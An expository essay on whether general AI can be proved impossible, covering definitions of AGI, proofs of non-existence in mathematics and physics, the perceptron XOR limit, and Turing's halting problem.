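# Can General Artificial Intelligence Be Proved Impossible?

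## What it means to call general AI impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do a broad range of intellectual work, unlike an ordinary AI system, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s a small group of researchers used the term for their goal of building thinking machines, which most of their colleagues found eccentric. AGI has since become a business goal, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that AGI may have arrived or be close.

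A few philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot exist or that nobody could build it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that producing a human-like machine by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time. The two claims differ in what the machine has to do, which machines they cover, and what the obstacle is.

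### The claim in words and in logic

In words, the claim is that nothing is both a machine and generally intelligent. Write $M(x)$ for "x is a machine" and $G(x)$ for "x is generally intelligent", and it becomes

$$\neg\exists x\,(M(x)\wedge G(x)),$$

which reads "there is no x such that x is a machine and x is generally intelligent". Logic treats this as the same statement as

$$\forall x\,(M(x)\rightarrow\neg G(x)),$$

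or "every machine lacks general intelligence". A single generally intelligent machine would make both false, and nothing else could. So a negative existence claim, meaning a statement that nothing of a given kind exists, is also a statement about everything. Someone who denies that AGI can exist may seem to be asserting very little, but the denial covers every machine there is, and on the usual reading every machine that anyone could build.

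That last step needs one more symbol. The formulas above could be true today merely because nobody has built the thing yet, as "there is no city on Mars" is true. To call AGI impossible is to add the word "can":

$$\neg\Diamond\exists x\,(M(x)\wedge G(x)),$$

where $\Diamond$ stands for "it is possible that". Landgrebe and Smith intend this stronger version: they describe their claim as "modal and universal", and spell it out as the statement that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

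The formula's meaning depends on how we fill in $M$, $G$ and $\Diamond$. A narrower $M$ or a more demanding $G$ makes the claim easier to prove, but the claim then rules out less. For example, a proof that no machine can do everything would still allow for a machine that does what people do. Even if we proved that no machine can learn to do what people do, somebody might still design one by hand that can.

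### What "general" means

The most demanding reading is universal intelligence, the ability to succeed at every task, or at every computable task, without exception. The phrase has a second use that can mislead. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the same name to a score that any agent has to some degree:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could specify. Each environment $\mu$ gives rewards that add up to at most 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a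 very low score because it earns little reward outside chess. A crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions led to rewards scores higher. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$, but the definition does not require an agent to succeed in every environment.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) classes Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible" on the grounds that an agent with finite resources cannot be strong across so vast a set of environments. That is a fair objection to requiring high reward in all of them, but not to the score itself, which can rank both weak and strong agents.

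The standard for human-level AI is much lower. A machine meets it if it can do the range of mental tasks people can do, about as well, by any method. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines the standard as "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with the kinds of test psychologists give people, on a scale where 100% means AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people do not have general intelligence. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but is far weaker than a program that is not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems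 with the time, memory and attention they really have. If they are right, people lack universal intelligence, and a proof that machines lack it too would be no reason to think human-level AI is out of reach.

"Human-level" is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or under what conditions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a typical claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Under an economic definition, it could not be judged without data on whether the systems replace workers. Aguilera Briones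 chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the general point does not depend on it. If whether a given system qualifies depends on the definition, whether any system could qualify may also depend on it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) writes the missing details into the notation, using $\mathrm{AGI}(A\mid\mathcal{T},\mu,\Pi,B)$ instead of a plain $G(x)$. Agent $A$ counts as AGI relative to a family of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, a distribution $\mu$ that fixes how often each task comes up (in Legg and Hutter's formula, $\mu$ is an environment), a standard of performance $\Pi$ and a budget of resources $B$. On this account, a claim about AGI that leaves out the distribution is ill-posed. The paper directs this argument against claims that AGI exists or is inevitable, but the argument applies equally to claims that AGI is impossible.

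The remaining reading is human-like AI, a machine whose behaviour matches the pattern of human behaviour, including its errors. Most people asked to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads will get it wrong or give up. A human-level machine may give the right answer, but a human-like one has to fail about as often as people do, and in similar ways. A machine that matched people in every respect would also be human-level, but a human-level machine need not be human-like, so a proof that human-like AI is impossible does not automatically rule out human-level AI. This distinction matters for van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because they write of "human-like or -level" AI but their formal definition is about matching human behaviour.

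Some people also use "AGI" in a looser sense that requires only breadth. In that sense AGI has existed for years, and the impossibility claim is already false. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. On his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general though barely articulate. People who call AGI impossible mean something more demanding than breadth alone.

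### What counts as a machine

Most of the formal arguments are about algorithms. An algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method, is a procedure that a person could carry out by rote, such as long division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions: the method consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it gives the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity.

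The phrase "no insight" is too vague to prove theorems about. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced it with an exact definition, the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an unlimited paper tape divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol. The device reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what to write, whether to move one square left or right, which state to enter next, and whether to stop. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it. Nearly every modern digital computer is in effect a universal machine with finite memory. So if no Turing machine can do a task, no program on an ordinary computer can do it either, however fast the computer is.

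The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that can be worked out by a mechanical procedure. Because it ties an everyday idea to a formal one, it is a linking premise, an assumption that the formal object in a theorem matches the real thing people use the theorem to talk about. Several very different definitions of "mechanical procedure" turned out to pick out exactly the same functions, which many logicians count as strong evidence for the thesis. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions would still agree if they all shared one systematic error. Turing thought that arguments for the thesis were ultimately appeals to intuition, but some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that it can be proved.

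The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can do by rote, but people often extend it to what any machine can do. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an imaginary counterexample to this broader claim, an accelerating Turing machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments, and it can compute things that no ordinary Turing machine can. The description contains no contradiction, but the thesis does not settle whether the laws of nature allow any device to compute more than a Turing machine can.

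"Machine" can mean any Turing machine, or it can mean any artefact, meaning anything people make, including a device that works on some principle other than running a program. It can also mean something narrower than either, a program produced by learning from data. Most present-day AI systems are of this sort. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's output fits the examples. The finished program runs on an ordinary computer, so a Turing machine could run it too, but a program can exist without any learning method being able to find it. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this difference. They assume that some algorithm behaves as people do, and ask whether anyone could find one by learning from examples of human behaviour.

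### Kinds of impossibility

Something is mathematically impossible when its definition leads to a contradiction. For example, no finite string of binary digits represents a number whose square is exactly 2, and no future invention will change that. An impossibility theorem is a proved statement, like this one, that no object in a precisely defined class meets a precisely defined requirement.

Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, but it conflicts with relativity, so the case against it depends on relativity being correct.

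Practical impossibility concerns the time and memory a task requires. One can check whether a formula of elementary logic is always true by writing out a table with a row for every combination of true and false among its parts. This method always works, but a formula with 100 parts needs $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$, which would take some forty trillion years at a billion rows a second. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle, but the time or memory required grows out of reach as the problem gets larger. The example shows only that this one method is hopeless, and whether every other method for this problem is too, which would make the problem itself intractable, is still an open question.

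Three options for each of three choices give twenty-seven possible claims. These four are enough to show how far apart they can be.

| Example claim | "General" | "Machine" | Kind of impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program succeeds at every task. | universal intelligence | any Turing machine | mathematical |
| No method can turn examples of human behaviour into a program that behaves as people do, within a feasible time. | human-like AI | any program produced by learning from data | practical |
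| No program will ever match human intelligence, because nobody can obtain the models it would need. | human-level AI | any Turing machine | "mathematical" in name, but see below |
| The laws of nature keep everything people build short of what a brain does. | human-level AI | any artefact | physical |

Someone can accept that no program succeeds at every task without accepting the other three claims. Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved the claim about learning. Landgrebe and Smith make the claim about models, which is hard to classify. They call the impossibility mathematical and say it has nothing to do with computing speed or hardware. Yet they do not claim that the workings of a brain would be uncomputable if somebody knew them in full. They deny that anyone can obtain the equations and the starting conditions. That is a limit on what science can find out, rather than a contradiction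 in a definition or a law of physics.

### Unproved, possible and likely

Even if every attempt to prove AGI impossible failed, that would not show that AGI is possible. A claim and its denial can both go unproved for a long time, and the eventual answer can surprise experts. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that they expected there to be a mechanical method for deciding which formulas of a central system of logic are provable. Nobody had then proved such a method impossible. In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that none exists, and Hilbert and Ackermann cut the sentence from the next edition of their book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

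Proving AGI possible takes more than showing that an impossibility proof fails. The direct way is to build a machine that meets a stated definition of AGI. Another way is to argue from something already known, for instance that brains are physical systems and that computers can simulate physical systems, and to defend each step of the argument.

Calling general AI possible also does not mean that it is likely soon. A forecast depends on costs, methods, funding and the pace of research, none of which are part of a claim about what could exist. Van Rooij and colleagues make this distinction when they argue against the idea that AGI is inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a feasible way of carrying it out, and that knowing the target exists does not provide one. The distinction also limits their own conclusion, because showing that one route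 to AGI is not bound to succeed, or even that it is hopeless, does not establish anything about the other routes.

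## How the non-existence of something is proved

Mathematicians regularly prove that things don't exist, so the common saying that you can't prove a negative is wrong. If it were right, nobody could prove AGI impossible. The methods mathematicians use in these proofs give a standard for judging claims that AGI is impossible.

### "You can't prove a negative"

In *You Can Prove a Negative*, Steven Hales (2005) points out that the saying "you can't prove a negative" is itself a negative, so anyone who proved it would refute it. This shows only that nobody can prove the saying. To show that it is false, Hales gives a counterexample, the law of non-contradiction, that nothing is both true and false. Logicians can derive this law from rules of inference alone. Hales adds that whether a claim counts as negative is largely a matter of wording, because any statement P is equivalent to not-not-P.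 For example, if you can prove that you exist, you can prove in one more step that you are not non-existent.

The rewording also works in the other direction, as with the two equivalent formulas for the claim about AGI. *The history of mathematical impossibility* (Lützen, 2019) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Equivalently, $a^n+b^n$ differs from $c^n$ for all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and every such $n$. Mathematicians prefer the negative wording because $3^2+4^2=5^2$ leads people to expect solutions for higher powers too.

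A claim is hard to prove when it covers a lot. *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative*, part of a logic course at the University of Texas at Austin, gives two examples. "Not all birds can fly" is a negative, and one flightless bird, such as an emu, is enough to prove it. "There is no life in the universe except on Earth" is also a negative, but to prove it we would have to examine the whole universe with methods that never miss anything, or have a model of the universe so exact that we would trust what it implied. The claim that AGI is impossible is more like the one about life, since it covers every machine that anyone could build.

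The journalist Tom Standage defends the saying in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011), where he complains that people keep demanding proof that a technology does no harm. He compares this to proving that there are no black swans, since one may exist even if nobody has found it. He is right about harm, but the difficulty comes from generalising from observations, and it affects positive claims just as much. "All swans are white" looked well supported until people found black swans in Australia. As Hales says, this kind of reasoning never gives certainty about anything. Mathematical proof avoids the difficulty because it doesn't rely on a sample. Observations can still give good support, and a later section discusses how strongly failed attempts to build AGI support the claim that it is impossible.

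### Contradiction, exhaustive search and invariants

In a proof by contradiction, one supposes that the thing exists and derives something that cannot be true. Suppose that some fraction has a square of exactly 2. Write it in lowest terms as $a/b$, so that $a$ and $b$ have no common factor. Then

$$a^2=2b^2,$$

so $a^2$ is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so $a$ must be even too, say $a=2c$. Substituting gives $4c^2=2b^2$, or $b^2=2c^2$, which makes $b$ even as well. But then $a$ and $b$ share the factor 2, although we chose them to have no common factor. So no such fraction exists. Nobody needs to test $99/70$, whose square is about 2.0002, because $a$ and $b$ could have been any whole numbers. The earlier example about binary digits follows immediately, since a finite string of binary digits is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

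One can also prove that something doesn't exist by checking every candidate, if there are finitely many. A sudoku puzzle gives the player some of the digits in a 9-by-9 grid, known as clues, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Enthusiasts had collected nearly 50,000 puzzles with 17 clues but had never found one with 16. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) proved that none exists. There are about $6.7\times10^{21}$ completed grids, which is too many to search, but most can be turned into one another by changes that don't affect how many clues are needed, such as swapping all the 3s and 7s. Keeping only one grid from each equivalent set leaves about 5.5 billion. The three researchers catalogued these grids, wrote a program that would find any 16-clue puzzle contained in a given grid, and ran it on all of them.

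The program relies on small groups of cells whose digits one can rearrange to get a second valid grid. A puzzle with no clue in such a group has at least two solutions, so a puzzle with only one solution needs a clue in every group. A typical grid has around 360 such groups of up to twelve cells. The program used an ordinary sudoku solver to test only the sets of 16 cells that included at least one from every group. The search took about 800 processor-years, while the first version of the program would have needed more than 300,000.

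Before McGuire and colleagues searched for a 16-clue Sudoku puzzle, there was already good evidence that they would find none. Adding one more clue to such a puzzle, in every possible way, would give 65 different 17-clue puzzles with the same solution, and no known grid had more than 29. It took the full search to prove that no such puzzle exists. A short argument shows that seven clues can't give a unique solution. At least two digits are missing from the clues, and swapping those two digits turns any solution into another. When McGuire and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved the same for even eight clues without a computer.

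An exhaustive search proves that something does not exist only if it leaves nothing out, which can be hard to check. A projective plane of order ten would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. Clement Lam and two colleagues searched for one by computer in 1989 and found none, as did an independent search in 2011. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, repeated the search with general-purpose logic solvers, which produce a certificate that other people can check without trusting the search program. They also found no such plane. But at an intermediate stage, which lists the ways to fill in part of the table of points and lines, the three searches got three different counts. These differences did not change the conclusion,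 but a program that accidentally skips the only case containing a solution gives the same output as one that correctly finds nothing. Even the new proof relies on some earlier mathematics that nobody had checked by computer.

The last method uses an invariant, a quantity that no permitted step can change. For example, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, even though 62 squares remain. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one white square and one black one. Placing a domino therefore never changes the difference between the numbers of white and black squares covered, which stays at zero. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which rules out every arrangement without the need to test any.

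An invariant can rule out a covering, but it can't guarantee that one exists. Removing the two neighbours of a corner square, along with two squares of the other colour from elsewhere on the board, leaves 30 squares of each colour. The colour count therefore doesn't rule out a covering, but none exists, because no domino can cover the corner.

All these proofs fit the earlier definition of an impossibility theorem. Each defines its class (fractions, sudoku grids, arrangements of dominoes) and its requirement exactly, and a single argument or search covers every member of the class. Nobody could prove in this way that there is no perfect poem, because "perfect" has no exact definition. No search could check every possible program, because there are infinitely many. Turing's proof about the halting problem, discussed in the next section, uses a contradiction instead.

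### A theorem applies only where its premises hold

The ancient Greeks looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method works for every angle. The proof turns the geometry into algebra. Starting from a segment of length 1, these tools can produce only lengths obtained by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Each of these lengths satisfies an equation with whole-number coefficients, and the highest power in the simplest such equation is always 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two.

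An angle of 60° is easy to draw, and trisecting it would mean constructing the length $x=\cos 20^\circ$. Since $\cos 3\theta=4\cos^3\theta-3\cos\theta$ and $\cos 60^\circ=\tfrac12$, this length satisfies

$$8x^3-6x-1=0.$$

A cubic equation like this one breaks down into simpler equations only if some fraction solves it. The only candidates are $\pm1$, $\pm\tfrac12$, $\pm\tfrac14$ and $\pm\tfrac18$, and none of them works. So the highest exponent in the simplest equation for $\cos 20^\circ$ is 3. Because 3 is not a power of two, the tools cannot produce $\cos 20^\circ$.

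With two marks on the ruler, the task becomes possible. Archimedes knew how to do it:

1. Draw a circle around the angle's corner, B, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks. Call the point where one side of the angle meets the circle A, and extend the other side backwards beyond B.
2. Keep the ruler's edge on A and slide it until one mark lies on the circle, at C, and the other on the extended line, at D.
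3. The angle at D is a third of the original.

This works because AB, BC and CD have the same length, so triangles BCD and ABC are isosceles. If the angle at D is $d$, then angle CBD is also $d$. Angle BCA is an exterior angle of triangle BCD, so it is $2d$, and the angle at A is $2d$ too. The original angle is an exterior angle of triangle ABD, so it equals the sum of the angles at A and D, which is $3d$.

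Wantzel's theorem is still true, since it is about a set of tools that doesn't include a marked ruler. The problem also becomes solvable if the answer doesn't have to be exactly a third. With a compass and an unmarked ruler, one can halve an angle repeatedly and so construct $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots$ of it, which gets arbitrarily close to a third but doesn't reach it in a finite number of steps. Lipton (2013), in *No-Go Theorems*, makes the general point that such a theorem doesn't constrain someone who breaks its rules. Mathematicians often break the rules on purpose. For instance, no real number has a square of $-1$, so they invented complex numbers, a case that Lützen's *A History of Mathematical Impossibility* draws on.

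Two centuries before Wantzel, René Descartes correctly concluded that trisection was impossible. He reasoned that ruler-and-compass problems lead to quadratic equations, while trisection leads to a cubic. Many of his contemporaries apparently accepted this, but Lützen finds it far from satisfactory. The idea was good, but it was not a proof because two steps were missing. Descartes had not said precisely what "solvable by ruler and compass" means in algebra, which Carl Friedrich Gauss clarified in 1799. Gauss's clarification serves as a linking premise, since it connects the drawing tools to the equations. Descartes also had not shown that the cubic doesn't reduce to a series of quadratics, which Wantzel later did.

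### No-go theorems in physics

Mathematicians can simply stipulate which tools count. A theorem about the physical world also needs true assumptions about the world. Physicists use the name "no-go theorem" for a result that is supposed to show that something is physically unattainable. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, breaks such a result into five elements:

- $P$, the physical assumptions, such as conservation of energy;
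- $M$, the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions, and the methods of derivation;
- $F$, the framework, which may be a physical theory, a model or pure mathematics;
- $G$, the goal, meaning the thing that is supposed to be unattainable;
- $B$, background assumptions from established physics that play no part in the derivation.

From $P$, $M$ and $F$ together, one derives something that conflicts with $G$ or $B$. At least one element has to change:

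$$\neg G\vee\neg P\vee\neg B\vee\neg F\vee\neg M.$$

Physicists have often concluded $\neg G$ and given up on the goal, but logic alone doesn't require them to reject $G$ rather than another element. The choice depends on how well supported each element is, and physicists can reasonably disagree about that. Dardashti doesn't intend the formula as strict logic. It makes little sense to call a framework false, for example, so $\neg F$ is better understood as a suggestion to try a different one.

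Dardashti thinks that physicists pay too little attention to $M$, the mathematical structure. Experiments can support a physical assumption such as conservation of energy, but they can show at most that a mathematical structure is too limited to describe what happens. That leaves open all the richer structures, and nobody has a list of them to work through. He concludes that no-go theorems are best understood, at first, as "go theorems" that point to the assumptions someone pursuing the goal could try to change.

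The opening example is a proof about hidden variables. For most measurements, quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of the possible results. Hidden variables would be further properties, so far unobserved, that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann claimed to have proved that nobody could complete quantum mechanics this way.

The problem with von Neumann's proof is an assumption about sums. Measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions always gives $+1$ or $-1$, in suitable units. The sum of these two quantities can also be measured, but this takes a different setup and always gives $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. Over many measurements, the average of the sum equals the sum of the averages. Von Neumann assumed that this holds in every state, including one where hidden variables fix every result. But in such a state each average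 is the same as the result, so two numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$ would have to add up to $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$, which is impossible. The evidence supports the rule only for averages in states that physicists can prepare, and individual results from three different measurements don't have to obey it.

Almost eighty years after von Neumann's proof, experts still disagreed about what the theorem meant. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion without justifying it. In 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron, who did not know of Hermann's objection, still described the proof as a "rather decisive answer". John Bell argued in 1966 that the formal proof did not justify the informal conclusion, and later called the proof "foolish". In 1993 David Mermin described the assumption behind it as "silly". In 2010 Jeffrey Bub defended von Neumann, arguing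 that Bell had misconstrued the claim and that the proof does establish something important.

By then physicists had long had a working hidden-variable theory, Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952. Later theorems exclude a narrower range of theories. One, by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, excludes those in which a quantity's value doesn't depend on what else is measured with it. A version that Lipton describes uses 18 directions in four-dimensional space, grouped into nine sets of four perpendicular directions so that each direction is in exactly two sets. The excluded theories would need to label every direction 0 or 1 so that each set contains exactly one 1. The nine sets would then contain nine 1s in total, but that total must be even because each direction is counted twice. As with the dominoes, counting excludes every arrangement. Lipton notes that people often take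 the theorem to exclude all hidden-variable theories, although it doesn't exclude Bohmian mechanics.

Dardashti's main case is a theorem about two kinds of symmetry that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. External symmetries involve space and time. For example, the laws of physics stay the same if you move an experiment a metre to the left. Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons, which respond in the same way to the strong nuclear force. Physicists in the 1960s hoped that merging the two into a single structure would explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and would put particles with different spins into one family. Coleman and Mandula assumed five conditions, including that only finitely many types of particle exist below any given mass. They proved that under these conditions the two kinds of symmetry can exist side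 by side but cannot mix, and most work on merging them stopped.

Between 1971 and 1974, three groups working on other problems mixed them anyway. Coleman and Mandula had made an assumption that was not among the five conditions. They had represented symmetries with a Lie algebra, a structure in which two operations $A$ and $B$ combine as $AB-BA$. The new theories used a graded Lie algebra, where some pairs combine as $AB+BA$ instead. Graded Lie algebras include all Lie algebras and others besides, so they allow combinations that the theorem does not cover. Physicists now call these combinations supersymmetry. Whether they occur in nature is a question for experiments. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, before the theorem was proved.

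Dardashti mentions several more no-go theorems that physicists found ways round. These are all cases where somebody succeeded, so we can't use them to infer how often that happens or whether current theorems will be circumvented too. Other no-go results have held up very well, such as the one from thermodynamics that rules out perpetual-motion machines. This is also consistent with Dardashti's account. If people keep running into trouble when they try to do without an assumption, they have more reason to retain it, and so more reason to think that the goal is unattainable.

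### Perceptrons

AI research has a well-known no-go theorem of its own. A perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a simple artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights and $b$. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert investigated what a perceptron cannot do, whatever its weights.

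The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is yes when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | $b<0$ |
| 1, 0 | yes | $w_1+b>0$ |
| 0, 1 | yes | $w_2+b>0$ |
| 1, 1 | no | $w_1+w_2+b<0$ |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, while adding the two "no" conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. No numbers satisfy both, so no amount of training will produce a perceptron that computes XOR. A perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right.

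This proof is complete, but it covers only networks with a single layer. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) cautions against reading it as a proof that multilayer networks are impossible. A second layer is enough to solve the problem. One unit switches on when $x_1+x_2>0.5$, which means at least one input is 1. Another switches on when $x_1+x_2>1.5$, which means both are. A final unit, itself a perceptron, answers yes if the first is on and the second is off.

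Many readers nevertheless thought the book's criticism applied to neural networks in general, and its reception was part of the background to the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and confidence in the mid-1970s. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that formal limits like this one made the leading approaches of the time fragile. They think money, hardware and the habits of research communities also contributed to the winters.

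A second possible obstacle was that training might never find the right weights, even when they exist. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so it belongs to a family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But this result is about the hardest sets of examples, and it doesn't show that the networks people want are hard to train. Companies routinely train today's large language models, which are multilayer networks.

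### Three questions for a claimed proof

Someone who claims to have proved that general AI is impossible should be able to answer three questions.

1. Is the definition right? The requirement has to be exact, and it has to be the one people care about. Even a perfect proof about universal intelligence would leave human-level AI open.

2. Is the theorem valid? It isn't enough for the conclusion to be plausible, or even true. In 2008 a 17-year-old entered a proof that there is no 16-clue sudoku in Germany's national science competition and later published it in a journal. As McGuire and colleagues recount, the mathematician Sascha Kurz then found a gap in it that is probably very difficult, if not impossible, to fix. The statement was true all the same.

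3. Does the linking premise hold? Real machines have to meet the theorem's assumptions, including any that nobody wrote down, as Coleman and Mandula's choice of algebra shows. Suppose a theorem is about programs that learn only from recorded examples of human behaviour. An engineer who also lets the program run experiments is then in the position of the geometer with a marked ruler.

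## The halting problem and what it leaves possible

The halting problem is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. The best-known impossibility theorem about computers is that no single algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call yes-or-no problems of this kind undecidable.

Some cases are easy. A program that prints one word and ends will stop, and a program that only adds 1 to a number over and over won't. Others are hard. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first number that isn't the sum of two primes, so it stops only if the conjecture is false. Running the program settles the matter only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop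 the next day.

The hard cases of the halting problem are programs that run forever without repeating. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that repeating loops are easier, because anyone who watches such a program for long enough will see it return to exactly the same state.

### Why Turing needed a definition

Turing was working on Hilbert's decision problem, which was to find a mechanical test of whether a formula is provable. Anyone who found such a test could have settled the question by presenting it, since other mathematicians would have recognised it as mechanical. To prove that no such test existed, Turing had to rule out every possible mechanical method, so he needed an exact definition of "mechanical method". The Turing machine gave him one, much as Gauss's algebra gave an exact meaning to "solvable by ruler and compass".

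Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, describes machines that are meant to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number. It doesn't mention halting. Turing proved that no machine can determine from another machine's description whether the other will print digits forever. From this he derived that no machine can determine whether another will ever print a given symbol, such as 0.

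As Hamkins and Nenu explain, this printing problem is essentially the halting problem. Any program can be altered to print a special symbol just before it stops and at no other time, so a solver for the printing problem would also solve the halting problem. This kind of argument is called a reduction. It proves that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that a solver for the first would also solve the second. Turing used another reduction to answer Hilbert. For each machine he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0, so a method for deciding provability would also solve the printing problem. Stephen Kleene gave the now-familiar proof about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

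### The proof

A program is text, so it can be the input to another program or to itself. For example, a program that counts letters can count the letters in its own text. The proof uses this fact to construct, for any supposed solver, a program that the solver gets wrong.

1. Suppose that someone has written a program $H$ that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program $p$ and any input $x$, $H$ always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever".
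2. Write a new program $D$ that contains $H$. Given a program $p$, $D$ first uses $H$ to find out what $p$ would do with its own text as input.
3. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ stops immediately.
4. Now run $D$ on its own text. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ runs forever. If $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ halts. $H$ is wrong either way.

In symbols, $D$ satisfies

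$$D(p)\text{ halts}\iff p(p)\text{ does not halt}$$

for every program $p$, and putting $D$ itself in place of $p$ gives a contradiction. So $H$ does not exist.

For example, suppose $H$ runs $p$ for a million steps, then outputs "halts" if $p$ has stopped by then and "runs forever" otherwise. When we run the corresponding $D$ on itself, it has to wait for $H$ to simulate a million steps, so it can't stop within its own first million steps. $H$ therefore outputs "runs forever", and $D$ then stops. We could add a special rule to $H$ for this $D$, but the patched $H$ would have a different $D$, which it would also get wrong.

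Turing worried that a proof along these lines, although sound, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he chose one that shows where the machine gets stuck. Suppose that some test identifies the machines that print digits forever. We can then build a machine that goes through all machine descriptions in order, keeps those that pass the test, and copies the first digit printed by the first machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Each digit takes a finite time, so this machine should print forever and pass the test. But eventually it reaches its own description and has to copy the digit it is computing. It never finds that digit, so it doesn't print forever, which is a contradiction.

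### The linking premise

The proof shows only that no Turing machine solves the halting problem. Concluding that no mechanical method solves it also requires the Church–Turing thesis. Turing acknowledged this gap, writing that he could treat "there is a general process" as equivalent to "there is a machine" only if he could justify his definition of "computable".

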